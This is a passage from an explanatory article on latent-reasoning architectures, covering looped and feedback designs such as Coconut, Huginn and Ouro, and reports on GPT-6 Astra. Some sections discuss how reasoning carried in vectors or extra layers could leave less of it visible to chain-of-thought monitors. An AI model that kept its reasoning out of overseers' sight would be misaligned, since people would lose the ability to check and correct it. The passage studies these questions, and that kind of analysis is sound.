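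In another experiment, the researchers put a meaningless count ("1, 2, 3" and so on) after each problem, which gave Astra more positions to compute at but no more layers. A count to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by 12 points. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit from rows of dots. Because the count contains no information about the problem, the most likely explanation is that Astra stored partial results at those tokens and read them when it answered.

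If so, some of its reasoning carried over from one token to another without passing through the words. However, the same trick, with a count of only ten, lowered Astra's score on a strategic reasoning test by 14 points, so the extra tokens also affect its answers in other ways. Deleting the count's keys and values just before Astra answers would help separate the two effects. If the improvement disappeared, Astra must have been using what it had stored there.

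## Models built to reason in vectors instead of words

If Astra did store partial results while it counted, those results could still only move up through the layers. Since 2024, several groups have built models that loosen this limit. Some feed a vector from the end of one step into the start of the next. Others run the same layers several times before choosing each token, so a result can pass through more layers. Researchers call both kinds latent reasoning, but only the first adds a route that an ordinary transformer lacks.

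### Two places to put a loop

The diagram leaves out the stored keys and values, which later positions can read in all three designs.

```
Ordinary transformer
token 1 → [layers] → token 2 → [layers] → token 3

Recurrence in depth
token 1 → [layers → same layers → same layers] → token 2 → ...

Recurrence across tokens
token 1 → [layers] → final vector, with or without token 2 → [layers] → ...
```

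If Llama 3 70B ran its 80 layers three times per token, it would behave like a 240-layer transformer in which layers 81 to 160 and 161 to 240 had the same weights as the first 80. As Raschka explains, each run normally needs its own keys and values, so the third run at one token reads what the third run stored at earlier tokens. The first run at the next token cannot read the third run's keys and values. Recurrence in depth therefore allows more sequential computation per token, but information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones.

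Recurrence across tokens removes the limit by feeding the final vector back into the first layer, so it can go through all the layers again at each token. In Llama 3 70B, this vector would consist of 8,192 numbers, while the token normally fed back carries at most 17 bits.

### Coconut

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), the best-known model with recurrence across tokens. They built it from GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

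After the question, a special marker switches Coconut into a latent mode. The model processes the marker as usual, but the program feeds the final vector back in at the bottom, in place of the next token's lookup vector, instead of turning it into probabilities and drawing a token. The two vectors have the same length, so this needs no new parts. The layers then produce another final vector, which the program feeds in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds (six for mathematics problems), a second marker ends the latent mode and the model writes its answer.

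The researchers first trained the model on full written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the text that followed the vectors, so a vector did not have to mean the same as the step it replaced.

They tested Coconut on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they created. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax, then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The real puzzles contain many more statements, most of which aren't needed to find the answer.

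| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same staged training, with blank filler tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same staged training, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Coconut used about a third as many tokens as written reasoning, even counting each vector as a token (8.2 against 25.0 in mathematics, and 14.2 against 49.4 on ProsQA). It was less accurate than written reasoning in mathematics but much more accurate on ProsQA.

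On ProsQA, a model that fed no vectors back did almost as well as Coconut, so the gain there came mostly from the staged training. On mathematics, Coconut beat the version with filler tokens by ten points, though both had the same training and the same number of extra positions. That gap is the study's best evidence that feeding vectors back helps.

The model also needed written reasoning to learn to reason in vectors. When the researchers skipped the stages and trained it with vectors from the start, it scored only 14.4 percent on mathematics, no better than a model trained on answers alone.

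### Whether the vectors do the reasoning

Hao and his colleagues thought that a single vector could hold several possible next steps, letting the model explore them in parallel. To check, they switched the model from vectors to words partway through its reasoning. In one puzzle, when they switched after one vector, the model spread its probability over four possible next steps and gave the most likely one 33 percent. When they switched after two vectors, it gave 87 percent to a step that followed from one of the other three. They compared this with breadth-first search, a method that follows all branches one step at a time.

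In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a model with filler tokens, which has no vectors to feed back. The pattern therefore can't show that feedback performs the search. When they removed the vectors from a trained Coconut model at test time, accuracy went from 98.0 to 97.8 percent on ProsQA and from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on mathematics.

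The second drop probably overstates how much the vectors contribute. A score of 7.7 is less than half of what Hao's model trained on answers alone achieved, so the drop came partly from testing the model in a situation absent from its training. In a variant whose training mixed the stages, removing the vectors raised the mathematics score from 30.8 to 39.1 percent. That model was still trained on written steps throughout, and may have gone back to writing them.

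A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one problem while inserting another problem's activity at the vector positions. In mathematics, this restored the other problem's output more than inserting activity from that problem's question did. On ProsQA it had no effect. So Coconut's vectors carry content that determines the answer in mathematics, but not in the ProsQA puzzles that made the design famous.

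*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports that four fine-tuned Coconut models lost at most one point on the ProsQA puzzles when their vectors were removed. The final answer was already the most likely word at the first vector, so the models had apparently worked it out while reading the question and then carried it along. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles, requiring each vector to predict the corresponding step. Removing the vectors from a two-layer model of this kind cut its accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Its vectors gave some probability to wrong branches as well as the right one, as Hao and colleagues had suggested. A transformer can evidently learn to reason in vectors, but one that has already learned to predict text may find a shortcut.

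Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped reasoning between general knowledge questions. A Llama 3 8B model's accuracy fell from 62.8 to 43.4 percent when it received another question's written reasoning, but stayed at 61 percent when it received another question's Coconut vectors. The researchers call the vectors placeholders. However, they had trained their models on a simpler set of logic puzzles on which Hao's model with no vectors scored 99.9 percent, so the models had little need to learn to use vectors.

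### A running state made out of words

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reasons while it is still reading the question. It reads a few tokens at a time. After each chunk, a small add-on takes vectors from near the top of the network and writes a short thought, such as "10*12=120", or nothing if there is nothing to work out. A second add-on compresses the thought into vectors, and the program adds these to the next chunk just above the first layer, without adding the thought itself to the text.

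This suits problems in which something keeps changing. In one task, a coin starts as heads and people flip it. The researchers trained models on sequences of up to 10 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 100. Thinking States was right 98.4 percent of the time, while a model that wrote out its reasoning after reading the problem was right only 12.4 percent of the time. With training on up to 40 flips, the scores were 100 and 64.4 percent. Thinking States updates the coin's state as it reads about each flip. The other model has to go back through a list longer than any it saw in training and find each flip in turn, and it probably makes its mistakes there.

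On school mathematics, by contrast, written reasoning scored higher than Thinking States, 60.5 percent to 42.2 percent, although Thinking States was 2.7 times as fast. Coconut scored 32.7 percent, slightly below a model trained on answers alone. Thinking States often calculated the wrong thing because it had not yet reached the question. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with eight flats each, and three quarters of the flats are occupied. The model worked out that 30 flats were empty, but the last sentence asked how many were empty on each floor. Moving the question to the beginning raised the score to 48.7 percent, even though the model had never trained on problems in that form.

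Thinking States feeds vectors back, but it computes those vectors from written thoughts, so anything the add-on doesn't put into words is lost. Its success with coins shows the value of keeping a running state in the right place, but it is weak evidence on whether that state needs to be wordless.

### Feeding back a vector along with each word

The design in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, by Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), keeps ordinary text and adds a vector to it. Once the program has drawn a token, it combines the token's lookup vector $e_t$ with the previous final vector $h_{t-1}$:

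$$u_t=W^H h_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The token therefore scales each number in the incoming vector by its own factor. The result, $u_t$, enters the first layer in place of $e_t$.

Feedback prevents ordinary parallel training because position 500 depends on the final vector from position 499, which depends on the one from position 498. Wang and colleagues instead run the text through the model more than once. After an ordinary first pass, they shift all the final vectors one position to the right, combine them with the tokens, and run the whole text again. Each pass processes all positions in parallel, and each additional pass feeds the results back once more. They trained a model with a billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using a single pass for the first three quarters of training.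 The extra passes raised the total computation by 28 percent.

The shortcut seems to limit what the model does with its loop. Wang and colleagues took four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, that the model had written one token at a time with feedback, and tried to rebuild the cache from the text. Three passes reproduced it with an error of about 1.2 percent, close to the rounding error, and gave the same most likely next token 99.9 percent of the time. A result can go round the loop at most twice in three passes. So although the design would let the model rework an idea over hundreds of tokens, this model hardly does. That isn't surprising, since its training never rewarded more than two rounds.

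The experiment also shows that feedback doesn't create a private state. The text and the weights still determine the cache, although one ordinary pass is no longer enough to rebuild it.

A newer design suggests that the final vector may not be the best one to feed back. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, tried each block of layers as the source in two models, and the best was the seventh of eight in one and the eighth of ten in the other. The top layer specialises in predicting the next token, and the next position receives that token anyway. In their design, each layer can read results from the same layer and those above it at the previous token. This raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights on 17 benchmarks from 45.1 to 47.0 percent. Most of the benefit came from results in the middle of the network or slightly above the layer reading them,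 not from the very top.

### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights and recurrence in depth. Two layers read the input, four layers form the loop, and two more turn the result into a prediction. Each loop also gets the output of the first two layers again, so that the model doesn't drift away from what it read. With 32 loops, the average in training, a token goes through

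$$2+4\times 32+2=132$$

layers in a row. At 64 loops, the most the researchers used at test time, it goes through 260.

They varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever runs the model can choose how many to use for each token. To save memory, they computed gradients only through the last few loops. The main training run used 795 billion tokens and up to 4,096 processors on the Frontier supercomputer.

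More loops improved accuracy, up to a point. From the lowest to the highest loop setting in the main results, accuracy on easy science questions rose from 49.1 to 69.9 percent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which guessing would score 25 percent, it rose only from 23.4 to 31.4 percent. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with twice as many weights and five times as much training text, scored 60.6 percent on MMLU. Raschka adds that gains on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while scores in mathematics and programming kept improving.

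Huginn starts the first loop from a random vector and every later loop from the result of the one before. Geiping and colleagues chose this design so that the loop would settle on the same result wherever it started. This prevents the random start from acting as a source of private state that other transformers lack, although randomness could in principle determine a secret number in a model without that property.

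In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used looping at a much larger scale, training their Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, the two models matched ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion weights on most benchmarks.

Ouro also learns when to stop. After loop $j$, a small gate gives a probability $\lambda_j$ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop $n$ is

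$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_j)$$

and the model stops once this passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.3 and then 0.5, the total after two loops is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.6 would end the process there. Left to itself, training pushes the gate towards always using every loop, so the researchers added a reward for spreading the probability out. In practice the gate saves little for now. Raschka notes that the published software runs all four loops and only then picks which result to use.

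Zhu and colleagues also found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per weight, but the looped models were much better at combining facts. This makes sense, because running the same weights again adds steps but no new weights to store facts in.

Four loops take nearly four times as much computation as one, so a fair comparison must give the ordinary model the same amount of computation. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token, number of weights and cache size. Running the middle half of the layers twice reduced training computation by between 6.8 and 18 percent. This reduction is worthwhile, but it doesn't indicate that ordinary transformers lack something essential.

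### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. According to the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the report described a technique similar to Huginn's and said OpenAI was using it sparingly to keep the written reasoning legible. Such a technique would add recurrence in depth but pass nothing extra from one token to the next.

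OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks that Astra very probably loops its layers, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The essay's guess is three or four loops over a network shallower than GPT-4.

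Even a factor of two could matter. The essay cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by

$$2^{\ln 2/\ln 1.3}\approx 6$$

The estimate is rough, and repeated layers may well add less than new ones. But it shows that Astra's horizon of perhaps half an hour doesn't require a hidden chain of thought hundreds of loops long. Raschka attributes Astra's abilities mostly to better training methods and data.

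Raschka also argues that looping doesn't in itself hide reasoning, because a looped model still writes its chain of thought as text and computes each token from that text. Astra's reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's at the same accuracy, but that doesn't show that some of it is hidden, since stronger models generally need fewer words. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, uses 80 percent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to do equally well. Raschka acknowledges that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning somewhat less useful for monitoring, mostly because it was shorter and less informative, but sees no evidence that looping was the cause.

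This is right when looping is compared with added layers. A 32-layer network run twice takes as many steps as a 64-layer network run once, and there is no obvious reason it should be harder to monitor. More depth of either kind does let a model leave more of its reasoning unwritten. Looping differs in how easily it can be increased. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that a company could run a model with few loops for now and add more later with little or no retraining. Huginn allows this, but the essay notes that other looped models become unreliable beyond the number of loops they trained with, and that the largest ones use only two to four.

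### Whether a carried-over state helps where it should

If transformers mainly lacked a state that carries over from one token to the next, adding one should help most on tasks that depend on a long series of changes. The fairest comparisons change as little else as possible. The Coconut rows below compare fed-back vectors with filler tokens, and the other rows compare a single full-bandwidth model with its feedback on and off.

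| Model and task | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, school mathematics | 24.1% | 34.1% |
| Coconut, ProsQA | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Full-bandwidth, school mathematics | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| Full-bandwidth, competition mathematics | 46.0% | 45.4% |
| Full-bandwidth, programming | 46.5% | 47.2% |

The prediction holds up fairly well for Coconut, which has no other way to pass on an intermediate result in a calculation. It also fits Thinking States, which did best on tasks involving coins and changing variables, and the small feedback models that Fan and colleagues built in 2020 to track an agent on a grid. The full-bandwidth model gains much less. It can write out its working, so the text already does most of what the extra vector could do. Feedback made little difference to its creative writing or to how well it followed instructions. Someone who believes thought must persist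 below the level of words might have expected larger gains there.

None of these experiments is a full test, because recurrence across tokens slows training. Coconut needs one pass for each vector, in order, and one more for the text. Amos and colleagues found that ten recurrent steps made training take about ten times as long for a Coconut-style model, and almost no longer for Thinking States. Thinking States avoids the slowdown because its thoughts are words that the researchers prepared in advance, so no position has to wait for another. The full-bandwidth model avoids most of it because it is trained with only two rounds of feedback. Both cases fit Mozer and colleagues' argument that a network able to track any changing state must give up some parallel training, since Thinking States does without wordless thoughts and the full-bandwidth model does without long chains of them.

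Written reasoning shares a practical advantage with Thinking States: a model can train on all the words of an existing solution at once. This advantage shrinks in reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce its own solutions one token at a time anyway. According to the essay on Astra, recurrent designs become more practical as companies put more of their computation into reinforcement learning.
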